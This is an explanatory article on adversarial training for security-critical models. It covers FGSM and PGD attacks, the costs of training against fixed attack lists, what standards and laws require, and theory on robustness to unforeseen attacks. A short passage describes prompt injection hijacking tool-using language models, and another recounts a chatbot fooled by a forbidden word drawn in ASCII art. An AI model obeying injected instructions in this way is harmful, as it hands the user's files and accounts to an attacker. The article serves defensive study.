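# Adversarial training for security-critical models: fixed attack lists, partial coverage and robustness to new attacks

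## Adversarial training and two ways it can be incomplete

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A developer alters ordinary inputs so that a model gets them wrong, then trains the model on the altered inputs together with the correct responses. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" in 2013. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers give the wrong label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have so far withstood attempts to break them. The other two are randomized smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification, which tries to prove properties of the output mathematically.

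A developer who uses adversarial training has to choose which attacks to include and which models to apply it to. Developers often fix the list of attacks in advance, and if a system has several models, they may apply the training to only some of them. Either choice can leave the system vulnerable. Much of the research is about how serious it is to leave attacks out, since a model that has learned to resist one kind of attack may not resist another.

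### A classifier with two features

Suppose a malware detector reads two numeric features from each file and computes a score by doubling the first and subtracting the second, so the weights are (2, −1). It flags a file as malicious if the score is positive. A hostile file with features (0.5, 0.2) scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the detector flags it.

Now suppose the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.3. Because the first weight is positive and the second is negative, the attacker can lower the score by lowering the first feature and raising the second. The altered file is at (0.2, 0.5) and scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the detector lets it through.

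The score fell by 0.9, which is 0.3 times the combined size of the weights (2 + 1). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. With *n* features, an average weight size of *m* and a limit of ε on each change, the attacker can shift the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of features even when ε stays the same. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, has 784 pixels. At the average weight size in this example (1.5), a change of less than 0.001 per pixel would move the score by the same 0.9. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for much the same thing to happen in them. NIST also cites another explanation, that image models rely on features that do not align with human perception.

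### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula, and most later work uses it. For a training set of *N* examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a training input, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's answer gets worse. A change to the input is written δ, and the perturbation set *S* contains all the changes the attacker may make. In the malware example, *S* is a square because each feature may move by at most 0.3 in either direction.

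The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most while the weights stay fixed. Training is the outer minimum, and it adjusts the weights to make the loss under the worst allowed change as low as possible on average. If the loss ends up small for every change in *S*, then no change in *S* can fool the model, which is a much stronger claim than resistance to a handful of known attacks. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for deep networks in general, so developers approximate it.

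The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), treat the threat model as an integral part of any defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Without such limits, for example, an attacker could replace the input outright. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to send queries. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds another element to the threat model, the computing effort an attack needs.

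### One step, many steps and a training update

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attacker's program runs the model on *x* and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the network, as in ordinary training, but computes how the loss would change with each input feature (the gradient) and leaves the weights unchanged. It multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε and adds the result to the input. On the two-feature detector, this gives (0.2, 0.5) in one step. FGSM finds the exact worst point in the square for a linear classifier like this one. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only close to *x*, so a single full-size step can miss worse points elsewhere in the set.

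On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and perturbations limited to 0.25, a conventionally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. After adversarial training against the same attack, it misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on two types of random noise within the same limit, and these misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples. Adversarial training therefore helped because it used perturbations in the harmful direction.

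Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a survey, describe training against PGD as the standard practice and write each step like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

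At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current point *x*ᵗ and moves by a small amount α. If this takes the point outside the perturbation set, the attack projects it back to the nearest allowed point. Starting from (0.5, 0.2) with steps of 0.1, the attack on the detector passes through (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.5). A fourth step would reach (0.1, 0.6), which breaks the limit of 0.3, so the projection returns it to (0.2, 0.5).

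Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, and with 7 steps of 2 and a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values up to 255. In both settings the steps add up to more than the limit, so the attack can reach the edge of *S* and then move along it. They started each run from a random point inside *S*. When they repeated the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated worse points may still exist, and the conjecture covers only changes inside *S*.

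One full training update puts both halves of the objective together. Using the detector again, with a batch of one file for simplicity:

1. The training program draws a clean input and its correct label: the file at (0.5, 0.2), labelled "malicious".
2. It freezes the weights at (2, −1) and runs the attack, which returns (0.2, 0.5), with a score of −0.1.
3. It computes the loss on the altered file, keeping the original label. With the usual logistic loss this comes to about 0.74.
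4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With a learning rate of 1 they become about (2.105, −0.738).
5. The altered file now scores about 0.05, so the detector flags it. The program discards the altered file, draws the next batch and attacks the new weights.

Step 4 treats the worst-case input as fixed, although changing the weights can also change which input is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that under certain smoothness conditions the gradient at the worst-case input is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Deep networks break those conditions, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked inputs still went down consistently.

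Implementations treat clean inputs differently. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues replaced each input with its attacked version. Either way, training takes a lot of computation because the attacks are repeated, and the model may still fail against attacks included in training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy (the share still correct under a stated attack) was only 45.8% against a 20-step version of PGD with the same limit.

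### Three meanings of a "pre-defined attack set"

A "pre-defined set of attacks" may mean stored examples, named attack algorithms or a perturbation set. The developer chooses each of these before training, but they leave out different things.

Stored examples are altered inputs that the developer makes once and adds to the training data. *Threats through use*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes a similar method, in which the developer generates adversarial examples as an attacker would and adds them to the training set with the correct output. It also warns that the result may not generalise well to new attack methods. Stored examples stay fixed while training changes the weights, so they leave out attacks on the updated model. Suppose more training on the stored point (0.2, 0.5) changes the detector's weights to (2.6, 0.5). The stored point now scores 0.77. This overstates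 how safe the detector is, because the second weight has changed sign and the worst point in the same square is now (0.2, −0.1), which scores 0.47.

*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind on images, in which the researchers could use only one fixed copy of the altered training images. On the paper's own robustness score, where higher is better, the trained model reached 89.13 on images altered to fool the original model, but only 78.61 on images newly altered to fool the trained model. The lower score was still well above the 58.03 of a conventionally trained model. Such a gap does not always appear. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than fresh ones did (17.9%), though they tested only the one-step attack.

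Some methods fall between using a stored file of adversarial examples and generating all of them anew during training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), alternated between examples made for the current model and examples made for a few fixed, previously trained models.

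Named attack algorithms, such as "PGD, 7 steps, limit 8", are in-loop attacks, meaning that the training program recomputes them against the current model at each stage. This largely deals with the staleness, but the list still omits every other way of searching the same perturbation set. A model can learn to defeat one search and still be vulnerable to the changes that search was meant to find. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with a large limit, and these showed no robustness to PGD with the same limit. This may be because a model can exploit regularities in how the attack builds its examples, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests for some one-step attacks.

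Testing with a single algorithm can also hide the problem. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a limit of 0.7. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get 70% of those right.

A perturbation set is the broadest of the three. The developer names no examples and no algorithm, only the changes that the model should withstand, and uses whatever search works best to look for them. What this leaves out is everything beyond the boundary. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues held up for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit in its training, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after. (The boundary was not a cliff in every direction. The same network kept considerable resistance when they measured the size of a change by its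 overall Euclidean length instead.)

An in-loop attack recomputes the examples against each new version of the model, but the projection step moves every candidate back inside *S*, so the model never trains on anything outside it. The original detector, with weights (2, −1), shows how much this can matter. With a limit of 0.25 per feature, the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, so the detector is robust on this file to every change within the square. An attacker who ignores the limit and lowers only the first feature, by 0.45, gets (0.05, 0.2) and a score of −0.1. The total change is smaller than the 0.25 + 0.25 that the square permits, but PGD cannot reach this point while confined to the square, however many steps it runs.

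*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as the change to an input that maximises the model's loss within some constraint. The attacks that the defender knows about at a given time form a "knowledge set", which grows as new ones appear. In the paper's motivating example, a developer deploys a model trained to resist small pixel changes, and a research group then publishes an attack that uses spatial distortion. This attack is unforeseen because the model's training included no attacks of that kind. To include it, the developer has to add a new constraint.

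Real attackers need not stay within the sets of attacks that researchers find convenient. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. A set limited to small pixel changes would probably exclude much of that.

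The set *S* of allowed changes is harder to define outside images. An altered malware file has to keep working as malware, so many mathematically convenient changes are useless to the attacker. Text has no natural unit for a small change, and the size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much it alters the meaning. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refused a forbidden word in plain English but failed to refuse it when the word was drawn as a picture made of characters. The min-max formula applies in these fields too, but only after someone decides what *S* contains.

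### Security-critical models, partial and full implementation

A model is security-critical when its error lets an attacker reach something protected. For example, a file that a malware detector misses can run on the machine it was meant to protect. Identity checks are also security-critical. NIST calls face recognition for identity verification an entry point to critical systems, and reports that in the second half of 2020 the service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and other people's photographs to try to claim unemployment benefits.

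A language model has little to protect when it only writes text, but it becomes security-critical once it has tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Its main vulnerability is then prompt injection, which is text placed in the model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. If the injection works, the attacker can use any files and accounts the user has given the model access to.

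So whether a model is security-critical depends on where it is used in a system. A small model that crops photographs before they reach a face matcher is also security-critical if a bad crop can produce a false match, even though it has no obvious security function.

Partial implementation means adversarially training only some of a system's security-critical models, and full implementation means training all of them. Neither term refers to the range of attacks. Published guidance tends not to make this distinction. In OWASP's verification standard for AI systems, the first level of the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* calls for testing models in high-risk functions against known attack techniques. The second level calls for adversarial training or an equivalent "where feasible". Adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence in use, appear only at the third level.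 A developer could plausibly meet the first two levels with one hardened model and a short list of familiar attacks.

Consider an identity check with two security-critical models, a face matcher and a detector of forged documents. The developer can train one or both, and can train against small pixel changes alone or against a wider range that also includes rotated images and printed patterns. (Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.)

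| | Training covers small pixel changes only | Training also covers rotations and printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial implementation:** face matcher only | Rotations and printed patterns are unforeseen attacks on the matcher. The forgery detector has no adversarial training at all. | The matcher has met more kinds of attack. Small pixel changes may still defeat the forgery detector. |
| **Full implementation:** both models | Both models have met small pixel changes. Rotations and printed patterns are unforeseen attacks on both. | Both models have met all three kinds. Any fourth kind is an unforeseen attack on both. |

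Adversarially training more models does not cover more kinds of attack, or vice versa. With two models and three kinds of attack, there are six pairings to cover. Training only the matcher against all three kinds covers three pairings, and training both models against only pixel changes covers two. These counts are a poor measure of risk, because a single uncovered pairing may be enough for an attacker if the system accepts a person when either model does, but may be of little use if both models must accept the person.

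## Why developers use fixed attack lists and harden only some models

A developer may have good reasons to leave some of those six pairings uncovered. Repeated attacks make training much slower, hardening can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, and some models belong to other companies. Security standards also leave most of the choice to the developer.

The evidence about these choices comes mainly from standards, guidance and surveys of practice. These can show what organisations have to do, what experts advise and what practitioners say they know, but it takes experiments to show whether a hardened model resists attacks. Advice may also have little effect on what organisations do. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition, says the most pressing challenge for organisations is putting frameworks such as those of NIST, MITRE and OWASP into practice.

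The surveys are small and deal mostly with awareness. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on models was significantly associated with education in security (p = 0.017) but not with education in machine learning (p = 0.101). With so few respondents, a couple of different answers could have changed that result. It fits earlier interview studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite. In one, covering 28 organisations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. In another, 72 practitioners showed low awareness of security threats because their work prioritised functionality. These findings don't show how many companies use adversarial training or how many apply it to only some of their models.

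### Why attack lists stay fixed

Developers must choose the perturbation set *S* before they can use the min-max objective. This explains why they start with a list of attacks, but not why they would leave it unchanged.

Developers keep attacks the same partly to make tests repeatable. Suppose 120 of 1,000 stored attacks fool version 1 of a malware detector, and 90 of them fool version 2. If the testers had written 1,000 new attacks for version 2, they couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the attacks were weaker. The draft chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, from OWASP's verification standard, includes a baseline requirement that developers keep a suite of attack prompts under version control and run it on every model update or release.

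But this is a reason to fix the test set, and a developer could still add new attacks to the training set. The two sets need to stay separate, because a model trained on the stored tests may learn only to pass them. Stored tests also become less informative over time. If the developer made the 1,000 attacks against version 1, the fall from 120 to 90 may overstate the improvement.

Attacks on language models are also slow to collect. Many come from red-teaming, in which people or software attack a developer's own system to find its failures. Someone has to write each attack, confirm that it works and supply the response the model should have given. If the interview studies are right about skills, few companies have many people who can do this. Software can produce attacks in bulk, but someone still has to decide which kinds to look for.

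OWASP's guidance now treats choosing attacks in advance as part of adversarial training. The current version of *Input threats* says that developers generate adversarial examples with one or more attack methods "defined in advance", and gives PGD as its example. The phrase doesn't appear in the 2024 version.

### What ten attack steps cost

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the model's answer and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each step of PGD needs its own forward and backward pass, because the gradient changes as the input moves. After the last step, the program needs one more pair to update the weights. With *K* attack steps, the total is therefore

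$$K + 1 \text{ forward-and-backward passes per update, instead of } 1.$$

Training with a 10-step attack takes about eleven passes, so a model that would take one day to train without the attack takes about eleven days on the same hardware. The 7-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes eight passes, and their 40-step attack on MNIST takes 41. FGSM takes only two, which is a large part of its appeal.

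The figure of eleven is probably a little high for an efficient program, because it counts all passes as equal. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a full backward pass takes two, about one of which is spent on gradients for the weights. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so it can skip those gradients and take about 2 units in total. The ordinary update then takes 3 units and the ten-step version takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or nearly eight times as much. Researchers have also developed methods that need less computation because they reuse gradient calculations for both the attack and the weight update.

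Training on stored adversarial examples avoids most of the computation that in-loop attacks need. Suppose a developer trains for 100 rounds through the data. Running a ten-step attack in every round takes 1,100 passes per training example. Attacking each example once and training on the stored result takes 10 + 100 = 110 passes, a tenth as many, but the stored examples are not updated as the model's weights change.

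Adding attacks to the list increases the compute further. If the developer has three ten-step attacks and wants to train on whichever does the most damage to each input, every update takes about 31 passes. Picking one of the three at random keeps it at eleven, but each attack is then used in only a third of the updates. OWASP warns that adversarial training adds significant overhead and scales poorly with model complexity and input size, so the overhead is likely to be greatest for the largest models.

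### Why developers harden only some models

Developers can spend the extra computation where an error would do the most harm. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has three levels, and organisations choose one according to the risk of their system. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI applications. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least this. Level 3 is for cases such as critical infrastructure. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for the assurance firm LRQA, likewise advises security chiefs to begin with the systems that matter most. (LRQA has a commercial interest, since it sells security testing.)

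Ranking models by risk is sensible if the ranking is accurate, but a team may leave out a model that has no obvious security function, like the photo-cropping model in the identity check.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, has said in a presentation that an organisation can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, and has to set priorities for each system and use. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% with conventional training to 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss may be smaller elsewhere, but even a small loss can matter in a system that handles many inputs. If a malware detector scans a million harmless files a day, a rise in false alarms from 0.1% to 0.2% gives its analysts 1,000 more to check every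 day. A developer might accept that for a model that attackers target constantly, but not for one they rarely reach.

Many systems also contain models that the developer didn't train. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems* cites the effort of collecting data and training big models from scratch as a reason for reusing pretrained ones. If a supplier offers a model only through an online interface, the customer can't change its weights and so can't do the training described above. A customer who can download the weights could do it in principle, but may lack the original training data and the computing power. Customers who can't retrain a model can only add protections around it. OWASP lists several, including limits on how often someone may query the model and less precise confidence scores, which give an attacker less information.

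Adversarial training is harder to use on models that are retrained often. Developers of malware, spam and fraud detectors often retrain them to keep up with new data. A detector that takes three hours to train conventionally would take about 33 hours to train against a ten-step attack, which is too long for daily retraining on the same hardware. The developer then has to buy more hardware, retrain less often, use a weaker attack or train that model without attacks. Retraining less often also weakens security, because the detector goes longer without being trained on new malware.

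### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards, guides and laws requires adversarial training of every security-critical model, and some aren't written as requirements. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST report known as AI 100-2, offers a common vocabulary for other standards and practice guides. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP started its AI Exchange, a collaborative document that includes *Input threats*, to help advance AI security standards. An organisation can ignore all three without breaking any rule, unless a contract or regulator requires it to follow them.

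AISVS comes closest to a requirement. At Level 2, its draft chapter calls for adversarial training or an equivalent. Developers also have to document their settings and make the procedures reproducible. But the call applies only "where feasible", which the chapter doesn't define, so a developer could argue that the cost or the lost accuracy rules it out for a particular model.

This wording comes from a working draft, and OWASP has since released version 1.0. The programme of OWASP Global AppSec EU (2026), a conference in June, described a standard with more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. The project's page now lists 191 in 12 chapters, so version 1.0 may well have changed or dropped the requirement on adversarial training.

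HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, has drafted a different kind of requirement. A company must evaluate whether it needs extra measures, such as adversarial training, to make its models more resistant to attack. It must document the evaluation, repeat it at least twice a year and after security incidents involving the AI system, and implement any measures it judges necessary. A company that evaluates all its models and concludes that none needs adversarial training can therefore comply. One of the metrics that HITRUST suggests to assessors is the percentage of a company's models that were evaluated, which could be 100% even if none were adversarially trained.

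Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures against adversarial examples, but the Article doesn't specifically require adversarial training. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* summarises the draft European standard in this area, which uses much the same language, including "where appropriate".

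Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

These documents also differ in which models they cover, and none has a category that matches "security-critical". The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The face matcher in the identity check could therefore fall outside Article 15, even though a false match would let an impostor in. HITRUST covers only non-generative models that the company produces, which excludes language models and anything bought from a supplier.

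The documents say little about training against new attacks. A company can consider them during HITRUST's twice-yearly evaluation, but HITRUST doesn't require it to extend its attack list, and a newly published attack doesn't by itself trigger a review. The AISVS draft addresses new attacks through testing. At Level 3, developers must use adaptive attacks to confirm that robustness hasn't measurably fallen between releases, but this requirement doesn't apply to a production system that aims for Level 2.

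| Document | Is adversarial training required? | Which models does it cover? | Must developers add new attacks to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS, working draft | At Level 2, where feasible; equivalent techniques also count | Not specified for training; tests against known attacks cover models in high-risk functions | No; Level 3 calls for adaptive attacks in testing |
| AI Exchange (OWASP) | No, it is guidance | Not specified | No, but it warns that training may not generalise to new attacks |
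| NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues) | No, it is a reference work | No model is under a duty | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, it is a catalogue | No model is under a duty | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No; measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, from December 2027 at the earliest | High-risk AI systems | Not explicitly, though systems must stay robust throughout their life |
| HITRUST, draft | No; the duty is to evaluate the need and act on the result | Non-generative models that the organisation produces | No; it must repeat the evaluation twice a year and after incidents |

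### A fixed list as a minimum standard

There is a good case for a fixed list as a minimum standard. The AISVS Project writes its requirements so that an assessor can check them objectively by testing, inspection or audit, and it excludes subjective or aspirational guidance. A requirement to train against three named attacks, with stated limits, meets these criteria, unlike a requirement to "make the model robust". A shared list also lets buyers compare suppliers, and small companies without specialists can follow it.

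Training on a fixed attack list also addresses the attacks that are easiest to try. OWASP names three toolkits for measuring robustness (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and Foolbox), and an attacker can download them as easily as a developer can. A security-critical model that fails against the standard attacks in these toolkits has a problem, even if it resists other attacks.

Checking compliance with a fixed attack list tells an auditor little about how a model handles other attacks. Suppose the standard specifies PGD with ten steps and a limit of 0.3. The auditor can read the training settings, inspect the logs and rerun the attack, and may confirm that the developer complied. The auditor still doesn't know how the model responds to a rotated image, a printed pattern or even a different search within the same limit. An auditor whose list included only FGSM could have passed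 the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM with a large limit, although PGD defeated those networks completely.

Auditors could avoid this problem by testing with attacks that the developer hasn't seen. The results would be better evidence of security, but the tests would be harder to standardise. Two auditors might choose different attacks and reach different verdicts on the same model, and an audit might find nothing only because the auditor wasn't very good at attacking. Developers can also train on the hidden attacks once they have seen them, so the auditor then needs new ones. A standard could reasonably use both, with a public list as the minimum requirement and unseen attacks added for systems where a failure would be serious.

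## What theory says about attacks outside the training set

An auditor who tests a model with unseen attacks learns only about the attacks that someone thought to try. A proof can cover every change in a perturbation set, including changes nobody has tried, but someone has to define the set first. Much of the theory is about what happens when the attacker uses a different set.

### Two classifiers and two attacks

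Take two linear classifiers that read the same 100 features of a file. Classifier A gives every feature a weight of 0.1. Classifier B gives the first feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. As before, a positive score means "malicious", and both classifiers give a certain hostile file a score of 0.8. (This happens if its first feature is 0.8 and all 100 features add up to 8.)

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. Lowering one feature by 0.1 takes 0.01 off A's score, so lowering all 100 takes off 1.0. A's score falls to −0.2, and A misses the file. B's score depends only on the first feature, so it falls by 0.1, and B still flags the file.

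A second attacker may move any of the features, as long as the movements add up to no more than 2. Against A, each unit of movement lowers the score by 0.1, whichever feature is moved, so the score falls by only 0.2. Against B, the attacker moves the first feature by the full 2. The score falls by 2, to −1.2, and B misses the file.

The general rule comes from asking how much a change δ can lower the score of a linear classifier with weights *w*. The answer is at most the sum of |*w*ᵢ||δᵢ| over all features. If no feature may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving all of them by ε, which costs the classifier ε times the sum of its weights (ignoring signs). If the movements may total ε, the attacker does best by spending it all on the feature with the largest weight. In symbols:

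$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_\infty$$

The subscript ∞ means the largest absolute entry, and the subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute entries. These two measures are dual norms. A's weights sum to 10 and its largest is 0.1, while for B both numbers are 1. Training against the per-feature attack reduces the sum of the weights, which favours classifiers like B, while training against the total-movement attack reduces the largest weight and favours classifiers like A. So training on either attack can make a model weaker against the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, credit Demontis and colleagues with showing this trade-off for linear classifiers.

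Robustness carries over when the new perturbation set lies inside the old one. An attacker whose changes total at most 0.1 can't change any single feature by more than 0.1, so B also resists that attacker. The two sets in the example overlap, but neither contains the other.

The example also doesn't rule out a classifier that resists both attacks. Mixing three-quarters of A's weights with one-quarter of B's gives 0.325 on the first feature and 0.075 on each of the others. This classifier also scores the file at 0.8. The first attacker can lower the score by 0.775 and the second by 0.65, so the classifier resists both, though narrowly.

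### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh showed that for some data no such compromise exists, whatever form the classifier takes. They used an artificial distribution that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with some fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals its opposite. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is a constant α divided by √*d*.

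With α = 2 and 100 weak features, η is 0.2. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 100 matches it about 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well by using the strong feature, like B, or by adding up the weak ones, like A.

The first attacker may move every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.4 here. This is enough to make all the weak features look like those of the opposite label, but not enough to flip the strong one. The second attacker has a total movement of 2, which is exactly enough to flip the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for any classifier *f*

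$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\right]\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *R* is the error rate under the worst change in each set. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already achieves one half.

In the proof, the first attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1, so they point to −1 while the strong feature still points to +1. The second attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1, so it points to +1 while the weak features still point to −1. The two kinds of altered input have exactly the same probability distribution, so the classifier outputs +1 equally often on both. That answer is right for the first kind and wrong for the second, so its accuracies on the two add up to 1. The same holds with the labels swapped, so its overall accuracies under these two attacks also add up to exactly 1.

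A second theorem covers per-feature changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of *N* positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels). The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. A classifier that ignores all *N* positions resists the shifts, but it then depends on weak features that the per-feature attacker can override.

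An attacker may also split the budget between two attacks. Against linear classifiers, this doesn't help when both limits are norms like those above. Using half of each budget would lower the mixed classifier's score by at most 0.3875 + 0.325 = 0.7125, less than the 0.775 from the first attack alone. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on this kind of data, combining noise with rotation is strictly stronger against linear classifiers than using either alone, if all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest. A developer who trains on each attack separately may therefore still miss a stronger combination.

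Natural data may not behave like this construction, which Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge is much simpler than real data. They also note that such results needn't mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their first proof works because the two attacks produce indistinguishable inputs, whereas real attacks often leave traces. Their rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images left black pixels, so a classifier could in principle detect a rotated image and pass it to a model trained on rotations. People can also read a digit that is slightly tilted or slightly noisy, which suggests that digits have features that survive both.

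Tramèr and Boneh suggest, more modestly, that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the construction. Their networks showed a trade-off on real images, but training on several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, far from the total failure in the theorem. The theorem is best read as a warning that adding attacks to the training list can create a trade-off that no training method removes. The size of that trade-off in a given system has to be measured by experiment.

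### A bound for unforeseen attacks

In Tramèr and Boneh's setting, the developer knows both attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a developer who trains against one perturbation set, the source *S*, and later faces another, the target *T*. They call an attack unforeseen when *T* contains all of *S* and more. A new kind of attack fits this definition if *T* consists of *S* plus the perturbations the new attack adds.

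Write *L*ₜ(*f*) for the average loss of a model *f* when the attacker makes the worst change in *T* to each input, and *L*ₛ(*f*) for the same thing with *S*. The developer can measure only an estimate of *L*ₛ on the available examples. The difference between that estimate and *L*ₜ has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)\big]$$

The first bracket comes from training on the wrong set of changes, so more data of the same kind may not reduce it at all. More data usually does reduce the second bracket, which comes from having a finite sample.

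To limit the first bracket, Dai and colleagues treat the model as a feature extractor *h* followed by a final classifier. They define the variation of *h* over a perturbation set *N* as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

This is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered copies of the same input, averaged over inputs. The bound is then

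$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output, and σ limits how fast the output can change with the features. The derivation follows the same chain. The gap between the two losses can't exceed the largest difference in loss between a point in *T* and a point in *S*. That difference is at most ρ times the difference in outputs, which is at most σ times the difference in features. Since *S* lies inside *T*, both points are in *T*, and the variation over *T* covers them.

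The bound requires finite ρ and σ, a target that contains the source, and the same distribution of clean inputs in training and use. It limits average loss, so the model may still fail on individual inputs.

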